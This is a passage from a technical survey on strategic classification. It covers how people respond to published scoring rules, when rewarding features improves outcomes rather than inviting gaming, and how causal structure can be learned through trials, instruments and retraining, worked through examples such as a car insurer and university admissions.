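½(C11·a_X² + 2·C12·a_X·a_Z + C22·a_Z²)

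C11 and C22 set the price of changing each feature alone, while C12 sets how a change in one affects the price of changing the other. The best response equates the marginal cost of each change with its marginal gain:

- C11·a_X + C12·a_Z = 0, because practice earns no points
- C12·a_X + C22·a_Z = 1, because each unit of Z earns one point

With costs scaled so that C11·C22 − C12² = 1, the solution is a_X = −C12 and a_Z = C11. Skill rises or falls one for one with practice, so I(f) = −C12.

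Let C11 = 1 and C22 = 2. If C12 = −1, agents raise both features by 1, and the outcome rises by 1. Raising the test score by 1 costs them 0.5 if they also raise practice by 1, but 1 if they don't, perhaps because practising makes test preparation easier. If C12 = +1, the lower-cost combination is a higher test score with less practice, as when people learn test tricks in the hours they used to spend practising. Agents then lower X by 1, and the outcome falls by 1. C12 doesn't appear in the equations that generate the data, so the records from before deployment are identical in the two cases. Even a company that knew the whole causal graph couldn't tell from these records whether its test would make applicants better or worse.

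The same arithmetic can turn against a rule that scores only a causal feature. Suppose skill is X₁ + 3X₂ plus noise, where X₁ and X₂ are two useful kinds of practice, and the company scores only X₁. If X₁ and X₂ have the costs that X and Z had in the second case, agents raise X₁ by 2, lower X₂ by 1, and end up less skilled by 1. To predict the effect of a rule, the company needs both a causal model and a model of how agents choose. (A later section looks at whether people best-respond at all.)

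In the example from Miller and colleagues, an agent sets her test score directly, so extra practice doesn't affect it. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) instead uses *soft interventions*, in which an agent adds to a feature without cutting it off from its causes. If C11 = C22 = 1 and C12 = 0, agents who set the score directly never practise more. With the same values and soft interventions, a unit of practice raises the score as much as a unit of test preparation does, so agents put equal effort into both and their skill improves.

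More generally, let each unit of skill raise the test score by α, and let agents have a budget of a_X² + a_Z² ≤ 10. They divide their effort between practice and test preparation in the ratio α to 1. With α = 3, practice and skill both rise by 3, close to the maximum of 3.16. With α = 1/3, skill rises by only 1. Yan and colleagues conclude that proxies, meaning features that result from the outcome rather than cause it, can be good incentives. Their example is the recommendation letter in PhD admissions. A letter doesn't make anyone a better researcher, but applicants can't easily change it directly, so the most practical way to get a better one may be to do better research.

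### From good incentives to causal arrows

No procedure that sees only an institution's records and the costs agents face can always find a rule with I(f) > 0 or correctly report that none exists. In the software company's two worlds, the records are the same and the costs could be too. The procedure should return a rule that rewards contributions if contributions cause skill, but report that no rule will work if skill causes contributions. Because it receives the same input in both worlds, it gives the same answer and must be wrong in at least one of them.

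Miller and colleagues extend this argument from one pair of variables to a whole graph. They assume that the causal graph has no cycles, that the noise terms are independent, and that every variable is bounded. They also assume that the graph's *skeleton* is known, meaning which variables are directly connected but not which way the arrows point. Records alone are often enough to find the skeleton but not the direction of every arrow. For example, the chain practice → skill → test score implies the same pattern of independence as the reversed chain and as a graph in which skill causes both practice and the test score. In all three, practice gives no further information about the test score once skill is known.

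Their theorem is a *reduction*, a proof that anyone who can solve one problem can use the solution to solve another. To find the direction of the edge between two variables A and B:

1. Treat B as the outcome and all the other variables as features. Add an exact copy of A as an extra feature.
2. Set the costs so that agents can change A for free, while changing anything else costs more than any score could be worth.
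3. Ask the procedure for a rule that improves B.
4. If it returns one, draw A → B. If it reports that none exists, draw B → A.

If B causes A, then A can't cause B, even indirectly, because that would create a cycle in the graph. No change to A can affect B, so the procedure has to report failure.

If A causes B, the proof constructs a rule that works. Each agent has a target value of A, calculated from her original features, and these targets raise B on average. The rule gives a score of 1 to agents who set A to their target and 0 to everyone else. Because changing A is free, every agent moves to her target, and the average of B rises. The target may depend on the agent's original value of A, so the copy of A preserves that value; otherwise, the target could shift as soon as she changed A. Since at least one good rule exists, the procedure can't report failure.

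Each call settles one edge, so a graph with 12 edges takes 12 calls. Agents don't have to respond perfectly, as long as they always get at least a fixed fraction of the best available payoff.

The second case assumes that for every arrow A → B, some way of setting A, which may differ between agents, raises the average of B. Miller and colleagues prove that this holds in *additive-noise models*, where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, if the distribution is *faithful* to the graph. Faithfulness means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it.

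To prove this for two variables, let B = g(A) + U. If g were constant, A and B would be independent despite the arrow between them, which faithfulness rules out. So g varies, and setting everyone's A to the value that maximizes g gives a higher average B than the existing mix of values. In larger graphs, additive noise also lets us find an agent's noise terms by subtraction and use them to calculate the best setting for her.

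The assumption fails for B = εA, where ε is independent of A and has mean 0. For example, A could be the stake in a fair bet and B the winnings. A larger stake makes the gains and losses larger, but the average winnings are zero at every stake. The procedure would find that no rule improves B, and step 4 would draw the arrow the wrong way. A second call with the roles of A and B reversed would expose the problem, because both calls would fail, whereas exactly one succeeds when the assumption holds.

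### Cost functions that contain the answer

Several earlier papers put their causal assumptions into the cost function instead. They assume that an action costs more the more it improves the agent's expected outcome, and costs nothing if it doesn't improve it. Miller and colleagues call such costs *outcome-monotonic* and prove a parallel result about them. Given the skeleton, a procedure that can construct outcome-monotonic costs from data can also be used to find the direction of every edge, again with one call per edge. For an edge between A and B, one treats B as the outcome and allows changes only to A. Then A causes B if and only if some change to A has a positive cost.

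A single cost function of this kind can reveal which features cause the outcome. Miller and colleagues consider a linear model in which some features are causal and others aren't. For an agent whose features are all zero, the function gives the cost of raising or lowering each feature by one unit. If raising a feature has a cost, the feature has a positive effect on the outcome. If lowering it has a cost, the effect is negative. If neither has a cost, the feature is non-causal. With ten features, twenty lookups show which ones affect the outcome and in which direction, so a lender with such a cost function would already know what makes people repay.

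Outcome-monotonic costs are also a poor fit for some cases. Under this definition, buying books that nobody reads costs nothing because it doesn't improve a pupil's grades, but books cost money. In the admissions example from Hardt and colleagues, the school could counter gaming with a higher threshold only because gaming was expensive.

### What the theorem does not show

Miller and colleagues write that their results are "not hardness results per se". The only barrier they identify is the familiar one, that observational data often fit several causal graphs equally well. A decision-maker can overcome it with an experiment. If the software company paid a random half of its applicants to contribute to open-source projects and later compared the two groups' skill, it would learn which world it was in. (A later section covers learning by trying out different rules on the people they score.)

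Later papers draw conclusions of different strength from the theorem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) takes it to mean that a learner has to assume something about the causal structure. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that controlled experiments are necessary in practice. This second conclusion goes further than the theorem, because background knowledge can also establish the direction of a causal arrow. For example, we know without a trial that a person's age affects their income and not the reverse.

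Yan and colleagues note that some methods recover the exact causal graph from observational data by making stronger assumptions about the equations and the noise. This works for many additive-noise models with nonlinear relationships, and for linear models whose noise isn't normally distributed. Observational data can't identify the graph in a linear model with normal noise, such as the one used for the software company. So the class of models for which Miller and colleagues prove that their assumption holds includes many whose graph a learner could find without any experiment.

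The reduction also requires a more general procedure than any real institution would need. To reveal the whole graph, the procedure must work for every choice of outcome and for cost functions that the researcher makes up. A school with one outcome and one set of pupils needs only a single rule that helps. If it found one, it would learn that the rule raises the outcome, which is a causal fact, but it could still be missing most of the arrows in the graph. Yan and colleagues give an example in which both the causal model and the costs are linear. By deploying at most two rules per feature and observing the results, a decision-maker can find every best compromise between accuracy and improvement without discovering the graph. They describe causal knowledge as "sufficient, but not necessary" for that task.

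In other respects, the problem is harder than the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes independent noise terms, which rules out hidden common causes such as socioeconomic status. It also covers only the task of finding a rule that produces some improvement, however small, and finding the rule that produces the most improvement is harder.

### When agents act on things nobody records

Xie and colleagues object to sorting features into causal and non-causal. In most real cases, they argue, people can't change an observable feature directly, only by changing something unobserved that affects it. A student can raise an exam score by working hard or by hiring someone else to sit the exam, and the college sees the same score either way. It is therefore sometimes meaningless to ask whether the score is a causal feature, because the answer depends on how the student raised it.

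*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) builds its model around such hidden actions. In its classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 6 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 10 points to one of them. If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating earns 10 points and an hour of studying earns 6, so students cheat. If the teacher changes only the weights, so that the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying earns 6 points and an hour of cheating or copying earns 5, so students study.

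If an hour of studying instead adds only 4 points to each score, a student could get the same result from 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, with 12 minutes left over. No weights can then make studying worthwhile. A more complicated formula wouldn't help either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any grading rule that never penalises a higher score can bring about the desired effort, some linear rule can too.

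The objection is sound against the simple advice to score only causal features. It is weaker against I(f), which remains well defined if one adds the hidden actions to the causal model, although the decision-maker can no longer determine it from a list of features alone. Models of hidden effort also raise causal questions. Miller and colleagues observe that Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the evaluator already knows which kinds of effort lead to improvement, which is causal knowledge. Xie and colleagues replace the causal graph with a choice between two actions, improving and manipulating. Their model requires the probabilities that an attempt to improve succeeds and that the decision-maker detects manipulation, which they propose estimating with controlled experiments.

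### Who decides what counts as gaming

A response can improve the outcome without being the one the decision-maker prefers. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of heart disease risk. Diet affects cholesterol, and cholesterol affects the risk, so both are causal features. A patient who takes cholesterol-lowering drugs reduces her risk, but her doctor may prefer that she eat better, since drugs can have side effects. Efthymiou and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker label features as desirable or undesirable to change, separately from whether they are causal.

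Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling a response gaming is often a moral judgement, usually made from the side of whoever runs the system. That judgement can't be derived from their formal definition. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a case described by Virginia Eubanks, in which a child welfare agency uses a risk score that counts a family's past use of public services, such as food stamps. Parents may go without food stamps to avoid a high score. This lowers their score but makes their child no safer, and perhaps worse off, so it counts as gaming under the definition. But the parents aren't cheating anyone, and the obvious remedy is to change the score.

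Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *When Users Control the Algorithms*, studied gaming from the agents' side. They collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm and analysed a sample of 718. Some users tried to influence the algorithm to reach a wider audience, manage their communities or resist intrusions by the platform, while others used similar techniques unjustly against fellow users. Burrell and colleagues argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling an algorithm that classifies them. They note that technical definitions of gaming, including that of Hardt and colleagues, focus on harm to the classifier. They also quote the legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky, who wrote that people's motives for gaming a system range "from parasitic, to benign, to downright noble".

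The label matters in practice because technology companies often cite gaming as a reason to keep their algorithms secret, as *From threat to opportunity* (2025) points out. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game decision-making algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even when institutions disclose a lot. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy tends not to last, because people learn about a rule by watching its decisions, and that while it lasts it favours insiders who know how the system works.

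## Hidden causes and the choice between accuracy, better outcomes and true weights

Shavit and colleagues argue that a decision-maker can gain by publishing its rule, because agents who know the rule may respond by improving, and the decision-maker can learn the rule's effects from their responses. The model also includes causes that the decision-maker doesn't observe but that agents' actions can change. In the bank example from Góis and colleagues, applicants couldn't change the hidden factor that affected repayment. When agents can change a hidden cause, rewarding a genuine cause may make outcomes worse, because the actions it encourages may also change the hidden one.

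### Actions with side effects

Each agent has a list of features x, and the decision-maker sees only some of them. The outcome is Y = w*·x plus noise, where w* contains the true causal weights of the visible and hidden features. The score is w·x, with a weight of zero on every hidden feature. Neither the decision-maker nor the agents know w*.

Agents change their features through actions, and one action may move several features at once. The *effort matrix* M has a column for each action, showing how much each feature changes per unit of effort. Effort a moves an agent from x to x + Ma and costs ½‖a‖², half the sum of the squared efforts. As before, agents stop where the marginal cost, which here equals the effort itself, matches the marginal gain:

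a = Mᵀw, so x′ = x + MMᵀw

Again, every agent who responds makes the same change, and their average outcome changes by w*·MMᵀw.

A decision-maker might choose w with one of three goals in mind:

- *Accuracy* means the smallest average squared difference between score and outcome after agents respond. An insurer that prices too low loses money, and one that prices too high loses customers.
- *Better outcomes* means the highest average outcome after agents respond. A teacher setting a test may care more about getting pupils to learn than about ranking them.
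- *True weights* means that w matches w* on the visible features. Such weights stay correct if the population changes, and they can guide other policies.

### The car insurer

Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical car insurer to show how these goals conflict. The outcome is the saving on a customer's expected accident costs, so higher is better. The insurer can't see how defensively its customers drive.

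| | Owns a car | Drives a minivan | Motorcycle licence | Defensive driving (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True causal weight, w* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of buying a new car | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of learning to ride | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

In the numerical example, people who buy a new car drive more carefully to protect it. Learning to ride a motorcycle teaches people how motorcyclists behave, but also gives them a taste for thrills.

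Suppose the insurer gives 1 point for a licence and no other points. Each unit of effort on learning to ride then earns 1 point, so customers put in one unit. The licence adds 1 to the outcome and the loss of defensive driving takes away 2, so the average outcome falls by 1. If the insurer instead gives 1 point for owning a car, customers put one unit of effort into buying one, and the average outcome rises by 2, although owning a car does not itself prevent accidents. A point for driving a minivan changes nothing, because neither action affects whether customers drive one.

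These effects add up, so weights of w₁, w₂ and w₃ on the visible features change the average outcome by 2w₁ − w₃. Doubling the weights doubles the change, so Shavit and colleagues compare only rules whose squared weights add up to at most 1. The best of these has weights proportional to (2, 0, −1), or about 0.89, 0 and −0.45, and raises the average outcome by 2.24. It penalises the licence, the only visible feature that reduces accidents. An insurer that used the true weights (0, 0, 1) as its rule would lower the average outcome by 1.

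### A proxy for a hidden cause

The minivan illustrates *omitted-variable bias*. Minivan drivers are often parents who drive carefully, so a regression that leaves out defensive driving attributes its effect to the minivan. If defensive driving is 0.5 higher on average for each unit of minivan driving, the regression gives minivans a weight of 0.5 when the true weight is 0. This bias is harmless as long as customers don't respond, because driving a minivan helps predict accidents.

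A proxy becomes less accurate when customers change it without changing the behavior it predicts. Suppose 200 of an insurer's 1,000 customers drive minivans. Of these, 160 (80%) drive defensively, compared with 320 of the other 800 (40%). The insurer offers a discount for minivans, and 200 more customers buy one. If these new buyers are typical of the 800, then 80 of them drive defensively. Now 240 of the 400 minivan drivers (60%) are defensive, so the gap between minivan drivers and other customers has halved, from 40 percentage points to 20. The insurer gives twice as many discounts, but the number of defensive drivers is still 480.

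Removing this bias would not make the rule safe. In the car insurer's case, a regression can correctly estimate the weight on the licence as 1, but rewarding the licence still causes accidents. The harm comes from what people do to get a licence, which the old records don't show.

### Learning by publishing rules

The insurer could calculate the best rule for outcomes if it knew M and w*, but it knows neither. Shavit and colleagues show that it can find the rule in d + 1 rounds, where d is the number of visible features. If the average outcome starts at 10, the four rounds go as follows:

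1. With no rewards, the average outcome is 10.
2. With 1 point for owning a car, it is 12.
3. With 1 point for driving a minivan, it is 10.
4. With 1 point for a licence, it is 9.

Subtracting the baseline gives (2, 0, −1), and scaling this to length 1 gives the best rule. The insurer needs only the average outcome in each round. It doesn't have to know what actions its customers can take, or even that defensive driving matters.

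Real estimates would be noisy. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 and each round has 2,000 customers, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.3. Errors of this size make little difference here. An insurer that estimated the effects as 1.7, 0.3 and −1.3 would choose a rule that raises the average outcome by 2.17 instead of 2.24.

Publishing a rule counts as an experiment because the insurer sets w itself and can assign customers to rules at random. These trials avoid the obstacle in Miller and colleagues' reduction, which concerns decision-makers who have only existing records. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) also says the problem is more tractable because the decision-maker can intervene.

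The insurer learns the total effect of each reward, including side effects, but not why it occurs. This is enough to choose a rule as long as customers' options stay the same. If customers later found that an old wreck also qualifies for the discount and bought one instead, they would have no new car to protect, and the benefit could disappear.

Yan and colleagues use similar trials to recover a whole causal graph, with one deployment for each feature plus data collected before any rule was deployed. Rewarding a feature leads agents to change that feature and perhaps its causes, but gives them no reason to act directly on its effects. Suppose the rewarded feature X is directly connected to another feature V. If X causes V, the way V depends on X stays the same under the reward, once X's causes are held fixed. If V causes X, the relationship changes, because agents are now changing X by other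 means. But the method assumes no hidden common causes, so an insurer with the minivan problem couldn't rely on it.

### Accuracy after agents respond

An insurer that cares about accuracy has to predict two things, how its customers differ to begin with and what their responses will do. Shavit and colleagues show that, apart from noise, the expected squared error is the sum of two corresponding parts:

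E[((w − w*)·x)²] + ((w − w*)·Ma)²

The *starting error* is the rule's error on the original population. The *response error* is the squared difference between the rise in the score and the rise in the outcome when agents respond. If only a fraction p of agents respond, the response error is p times as large. The formula holds only if agents' changes are uncorrelated with their original features. When all agents make the same change, this means measuring features relative to their averages.

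To put numbers on the insurer's choices, suppose every feature has a variance of 1, minivan driving and defensive driving have a correlation of 0.5, and the features are otherwise unrelated. All customers respond. The weights are for car, minivan and licence, in that order:

| Rule | Weights | Change in average outcome | Starting error | Response error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on old records | (0, 0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 4.75 |
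| True weights | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Best for outcomes | (0.89, 0, −0.45) | +2.24 | 3.89 | 1.53 | 5.42 |
| Best for accuracy | (0.32, 0.5, 0.52) | +0.13 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 1.15 |

Under the regression rule, customers learn to ride, so their scores rise by 1 while their outcomes fall by 1. This gap of 2 accounts for the response error of 4. The most accurate rule gives less weight to the licence and some to car ownership, so that scores and outcomes move by similar amounts. This rule hardly improves outcomes, and two of its three weights are far from the true ones.

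The formula leaves out a simple remedy. If every score is too high by 2, the insurer can subtract 2 from all of them. The regression rule would then have an error of 0.75, the lowest of all, but it would still cause accidents. The remedy works less well when customers respond differently from one another. If half of them respond, half the scores are 2 too high, and subtracting 1 from every score leaves each one wrong by 1.

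Without such a correction, the most accurate rule is hard to find, because the response error involves fourth powers of the weights and a search can get stuck in a local minimum. Shavit and colleagues prove that an efficient search exists if the regression rule overestimates the effect of the response, meaning that the response raises scores by more than it raises outcomes. The example meets this condition.

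In the proof, the rules that predict the effect of the response exactly form an ellipse in the space of possible weights. Rules outside the ellipse overestimate the effect, and the total error there is convex, so a search has no false minima. Rules inside it underestimate the effect, and the error there may be irregular. But no rule inside can be the best, because moving from it in a straight line towards the regression rule lowers the starting error, and the response error is zero at the edge of the ellipse. The decision-maker can therefore replace the total error inside the ellipse with the starting error alone, which makes the whole surface convex. Comparing average scores with average outcomes shows whether a rule is inside or outside the ellipse.

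The number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of visible features. The same search can optimise a weighted mix of accuracy and outcomes for a lender that cares about both. The guarantee doesn't apply if the regression rule underestimates the response. Shavit and colleagues explain that a decision-maker can correct an overestimate by reducing the weights that are too high, but would have to raise each weight by an unknown amount to correct an underestimate.

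### Why true weights require visible causes

A decision-maker that sees every cause of the outcome can estimate w* by regression, as long as the features vary enough to separate their effects. Regression can't separate the effects of two features that always move together, so Shavit and colleagues use rewards to create variation. They first collect data with no rule, then reward each feature in turn to learn how agents respond. They use these responses to calculate which rule would produce the most informative data, publish that rule, and run the regression on the resulting data. If neither natural variation nor any available action separates two features, nobody can tell their effects apart.

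The proof that the most informative rule is easy to calculate has a gap. It treats the quantity to be maximised as a concave function of the weights, but with a single feature this function is a parabola that opens upwards. The decision-maker can still recover w* by running the regression on the pooled data from all earlier rounds.

Shavit and colleagues also state that w* serves all three goals when every feature is visible. That is true for accuracy, but for outcomes it depends on how agents supply effort. Suppose two visible features each have a true weight of 0.71, and a unit of effort raises one by 1 or the other by 3. Using the true weights as the rule raises the average outcome by 5. Weights of 0.11 and 0.99 raise it by 6.4, because agents do more when the reward is on the feature they can change easily. In Yan and colleagues' model, agents have a fixed amount of effort to divide among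 features. If all the features are direct or indirect causes of the outcome and there are no hidden common causes, a score equal to the expected outcome is best for both accuracy and outcomes. The division of effort that raises this score the most also raises the outcome the most.

With hidden features, even unlimited trials may leave w* undetermined. In a second possible world, owning a car saves 2 by itself and having a licence costs 1. The hidden feature is temperament, which affects accidents but cannot be changed. In this world, temperament happens to be worse by 2 for each unit of car ownership and better by 2 for each unit of licence holding. These differences exactly offset the new weights, so the records from before any rule are the same as in the original example. The responses to rules are also the same, since rewarding cars raises the average outcome by 2 and rewarding licences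 lowers it by 1 in both worlds. But the true weights on the visible features are now (2, 0, −1) instead of (0, 0, 1). The insurer cannot find out which world it is in by publishing any rule, so the true weights are not identifiable.

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, show how to recover the true weights when a hidden cause affects both the features and the outcome but people can't change it. In their university example, the hidden cause is a student's background, which affects both school grades and college results. The published rule can then serve as an *instrument*, meaning something that changes the features and affects the outcome only through them. If raising the rule's weight on school grades by one unit raises average school grades by 0.4 and college grades by 0.2, the true weight on school grades is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

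The instrument method was tested on simulated applicants modelled on the records of 1,000 real students. In the simulation, SAT scores had no effect on college grades, but students from advantaged backgrounds had both higher scores and higher grades. Ordinary regression wrongly estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised grades by 0.05 grade points, while the instrument method's estimate converged on zero. The simulated applicants followed the method's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

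The same calculation gives the car insurer a weight of 2 for cars and −1 for licences. Those are the true weights if the hidden feature is a fixed temperament, but they are wrong in Shavit and colleagues' original example, where the rule also affects accidents by changing how defensively people drive. Harris and colleagues suggest that their own model suits university admissions and that Shavit and colleagues' model suits car insurance. A decision-maker has to use other knowledge to judge whether agents can change the hidden causes.

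### What the trials cost

While the trials run, some people face rules that make them worse off. In the insurer's four rounds, a quarter of the customers have an incentive to learn to ride, and they have more accidents as a result. In the baseline round, the insurer ignores risk, so careful and careless drivers pay the same. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms substantially reduce accuracy during exploration.

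Each round also lasts until its outcomes are known. If an insurer needs a year to count accidents, testing 20 features one after another takes 21 years. If its goal is better outcomes, it could run all 21 rules at once on separate groups, because none of them depends on earlier results. It can't do this when searching for the most accurate rule, because each step depends on the one before. Shavit and colleagues recommend their methods mainly where outcomes arrive quickly, as with short-term creditworthiness rather than long-term professional success.

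The insurer also never tested the best rule for outcomes, which is an extrapolation. It rewarded licences, found that outcomes fell by 1, and inferred that penalising licences would raise outcomes by 1. This inference holds only if customers would do the reverse of learning to ride and become more careful as a result. If they stay as they are, the rule raises the average outcome by only 1.79, less than the 2 that the insurer would get from rewarding car ownership alone. Testing the final rule in another round would reveal the shortfall, but the insurer would still have to find a better rule.

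Shavit and colleagues assume that new agents arrive each round. Suppose the insurer instead tests its rules on the same customers, who keep their new cars and careful habits after the car reward ends. The average outcome in the licence round is then 10 + 2 − 1 = 11. The insurer would conclude that rewarding licences prevents accidents, when it causes them. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) models an agent who returns each round, can accumulate effort, and maximises their total score over time. Such an agent would also consider how long a reward will last. Few people would buy a car for a discount that ends with the trial, so a short trial could miss much of a permanent rule's effect.

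Running the rules at the same time on different customers avoids the long wait and the carry-over, but means that two identical customers pay different premiums. Podimata notes that using randomised rules can be legally problematic. Harris and colleagues accept that random rules may seem unfair and suggest making only small random changes to a reasonable rule. Small changes slow down learning, however. Under their guarantee, halving the spread of the changes requires sixteen times as many applicants for the same precision. (The usual standard-error formula is less pessimistic and gives four times as many.)

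An experiment in Kenya shows that researchers can assign people different rules with their agreement. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) studied 1,557 people through an app that recorded their phone use and paid them according to a rule. The design resembles that of Shavit and colleagues. Control weeks provided a baseline, and in other weeks the app rewarded a single behaviour, such as sending texts in the evening. Three ethics boards approved the study. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that each participant received a randomly assigned challenge every week and could decline it. Those who took part earned between 50 and 1,000 shillings a week, whatever the rule.

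An unlucky assignment therefore did participants little harm, whereas one made by a lender could leave someone without a loan. Björkegren and colleagues measured how much people change their behaviour when a rule rewards it, but an insurer would also need to know how those changes affect the outcome, and their model assumes that they have no effect.

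## How ordinary retraining can reveal causes

The car insurer ran planned trials to learn which rewards prevented accidents. Bechavod and colleagues ask whether a decision-maker could learn about causes simply by keeping its model up to date. In their example, a university's old records show that an applicant's school grades and the make of car her parents drive to the visit day both predict her success. Grades affect success, while the car is only a proxy for other things that do.

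### Grades and cars

In the extreme case, the two features always match, so an applicant whose grades are one unit above average also arrives in a car one unit above average. The true weights are (1, 0), but any two weights that add up to 1 give each applicant the same score as the true weights do. The rules (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and even (−3, 4) therefore fit the old records equally well, however many there are.

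Suppose the university publishes (0.5, 0.5). If an applicant rents a better car, raising that feature by 1, her score rises by 0.5 but her chances of success stay the same. The rule that fitted the past perfectly now overpredicts by 0.5, and it underpredicts by 0.5 for an applicant who raises her grades by 1.

Bechavod and colleagues show that retraining can correct this through a loop:

1. Each applicant has a fixed budget and spends all of it on the feature that earns the most points for its cost. If improving grades costs twice as much as improving the car, everyone rents a car.
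2. The new records contain applicants whose cars are one unit better than their grades. They do only as well at university as their grades would suggest.
3. The university refits its rule by least squares on all its records, old and new. The old records require the two weights to add up to 1, and the new ones require the weight on cars to be 0. Only (1, 0) fits both.
4. Renting a car no longer earns points, so the next applicants work on their grades. Their results improve, which confirms the weight on grades.

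The correction requires data from more people when the results contain random noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the records of 400 applicants with rented cars are enough to estimate the weight on cars to within about 0.05.

The university needs applicants to respond to its rule, and it needs the rule to change. Without responses, the two features always match, so the records can't separate their effects. With a fixed rule, applicants may work on only one feature, and the records then reveal little about the others. Suppose a third feature, the price of the applicant's suit, also matches grades, and everyone works only on grades. The records now show that grades have a weight of 1 and that the other two weights cancel out, but not what those two weights are. A rule that added 5 points for the car and deducted 5 for the suit would fit every record.

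### Why the old records matter

The retraining that Perdomo and colleagues analysed uses only the data produced by the latest model. In the example with suits, that could keep the university from ever finding the true weights. Suppose cars and suits each take half as much effort to improve as grades. Suppose also that when several rules fit equally well, the university chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the *minimum-norm* solution.

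After a year of rented cars, the university can infer from the latest records that cars have no weight and that the weights on grades and suits add up to 1. It publishes (0.5, 0, 0.5), in the order grades, car, suit, and applicants buy better suits. The next year's records show that suits have no weight but don't rule out cars, so the university publishes (0.5, 0.5, 0) and applicants go back to renting cars. The two rules alternate forever. A university that kept all its records would know after two years that neither cars nor suits matter, and would publish (1, 0, 0).

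Old data also help with the separate problem of reaching a stable model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on datasets from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest one alone. Farina and Perdomo's stability guarantee for retraining also relies on the full history. But pooling data from different years to find causes assumes that the true weights stay the same. If grades mattered more ten years ago than they do now, the old records will bias the estimate.

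### When retraining gets stuck

Even with all the records, retraining can fail to find the true weights. Suppose a school scores pupils on exercises completed and books read, and the true weights are 1 for exercises and 2 for books. Every pupil starts at zero on both and can raise either one by 1. The school begins with more weight on exercises.

All the pupils do exercises, and each achieves an outcome of 1. From these records, the school can infer that exercises have a weight of 1, but any weight on books fits them. The school publishes the minimum-norm solution, (1, 0), so the next pupils do exercises again. Because nobody reads a book, the school never learns that reading would have doubled the outcome.

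The school's predictions are perfect throughout. The rule (1, 0) is performatively stable, and since its error is zero, it is also performatively optimal. A school that monitored only its accuracy would have no reason to change anything.

Bechavod and colleagues fix this by breaking ties differently. The learner starts from the minimum-norm solution and adds a large weight in a direction perpendicular to every recorded set of features. Because it is perpendicular, the added weight doesn't change the score of anyone in the records, so the new rule fits them as well as the old one did. But it puts a large weight on at least one feature that nobody has yet changed. In the school's case, the addition might be (0, 3), giving a rule of (1, 3). Pupils now read, each achieves an outcome of 2, and the next refit gives the true weights.

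Tie-breaking can produce strange rules, however. In the original example with grades and cars, the perpendicular direction raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. Changing each by 2 gives either (2.5, −1.5) or (−1.5, 2.5). The procedure allows both, and the second deducts points for good grades. Bechavod and colleagues prefer retraining to planned trials partly because a bank may not want to ignore most of a customer's data in order to learn. A bank would probably be just as reluctant to publish a rule that penalizes good grades. Tie-breaking is also an experiment, although the learner needs it only when the records leave some weights undetermined.

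### How many people it takes

With d features, the learner needs at most d periods to induce someone to change each of them. Bechavod and colleagues prove that if T agents are divided into about d equal periods, the distance between the estimated and the true weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

d × √(d log d / T)

Halving this bound takes four times as many agents. Keeping the bound the same while going from 10 features to 20 takes about ten times as many. This is partly because agents may work on a given feature in only one period, so only about T/d of them provide information about it. This is particularly likely for useless features, because agents stop changing them once their weight is close to zero. The constant also grows if agents tend to change several features together. These are worst-case figures, so a real learner might need fewer agents. But a university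 that uses 20 features could still need 20 rounds of admissions, about as many as planned trials would take.

### What the result depends on

For retraining to reveal causes, agents must make real changes. A student who studies for an exam raises both her mark and her mastery of the subject, while one who cheats raises only the mark. If everyone cheated, the university would conclude that exam marks don't matter. If half of them cheated, it would estimate a weight half as large as the true one. That is a fair estimate of what rewarding marks achieves at present, but it would be wrong once the university supervised its exams properly.

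In the model, each agent changes one feature, and the change doesn't affect the agent's other features. Bechavod and colleagues note that this assumption is stricter than necessary. Their result also holds for other patterns of response, provided that features don't always change in fixed proportion to one another.

The effects must also be linear and must not depend on the published rule. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, point out that Bechavod, Shavit, Harris and their colleagues all look for a relationship between features and outcomes that stays fixed while the features change. Decisions based on the score can change that relationship. Suppose the university awards scholarships by score, and the money improves a student's results by 0.4 for each extra point of score. Under the rule (0.5, 0.5), renting a car adds half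 a point to the student's score, so the student's results improve by 0.2 and the car appears to have helped.

Finally, the university must record every cause that is correlated with the features. In the earlier case, SAT scores have no effect on college results, but both reflect a student's background. Suppose applicants whose SAT scores are naturally one unit higher do 0.5 better at college. Applicants also respond to the university's changing rules, which adds variation in SAT scores that is unrelated to background. If the added variance is a tenth of the natural variance, least squares gives SAT scores a weight of 0.5/1.1 = 0.45. If the two are equal, the weight is still 0.25. More applicants wouldn't help, because least squares averages the two kinds of variation together.

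### The published rule as an instrument

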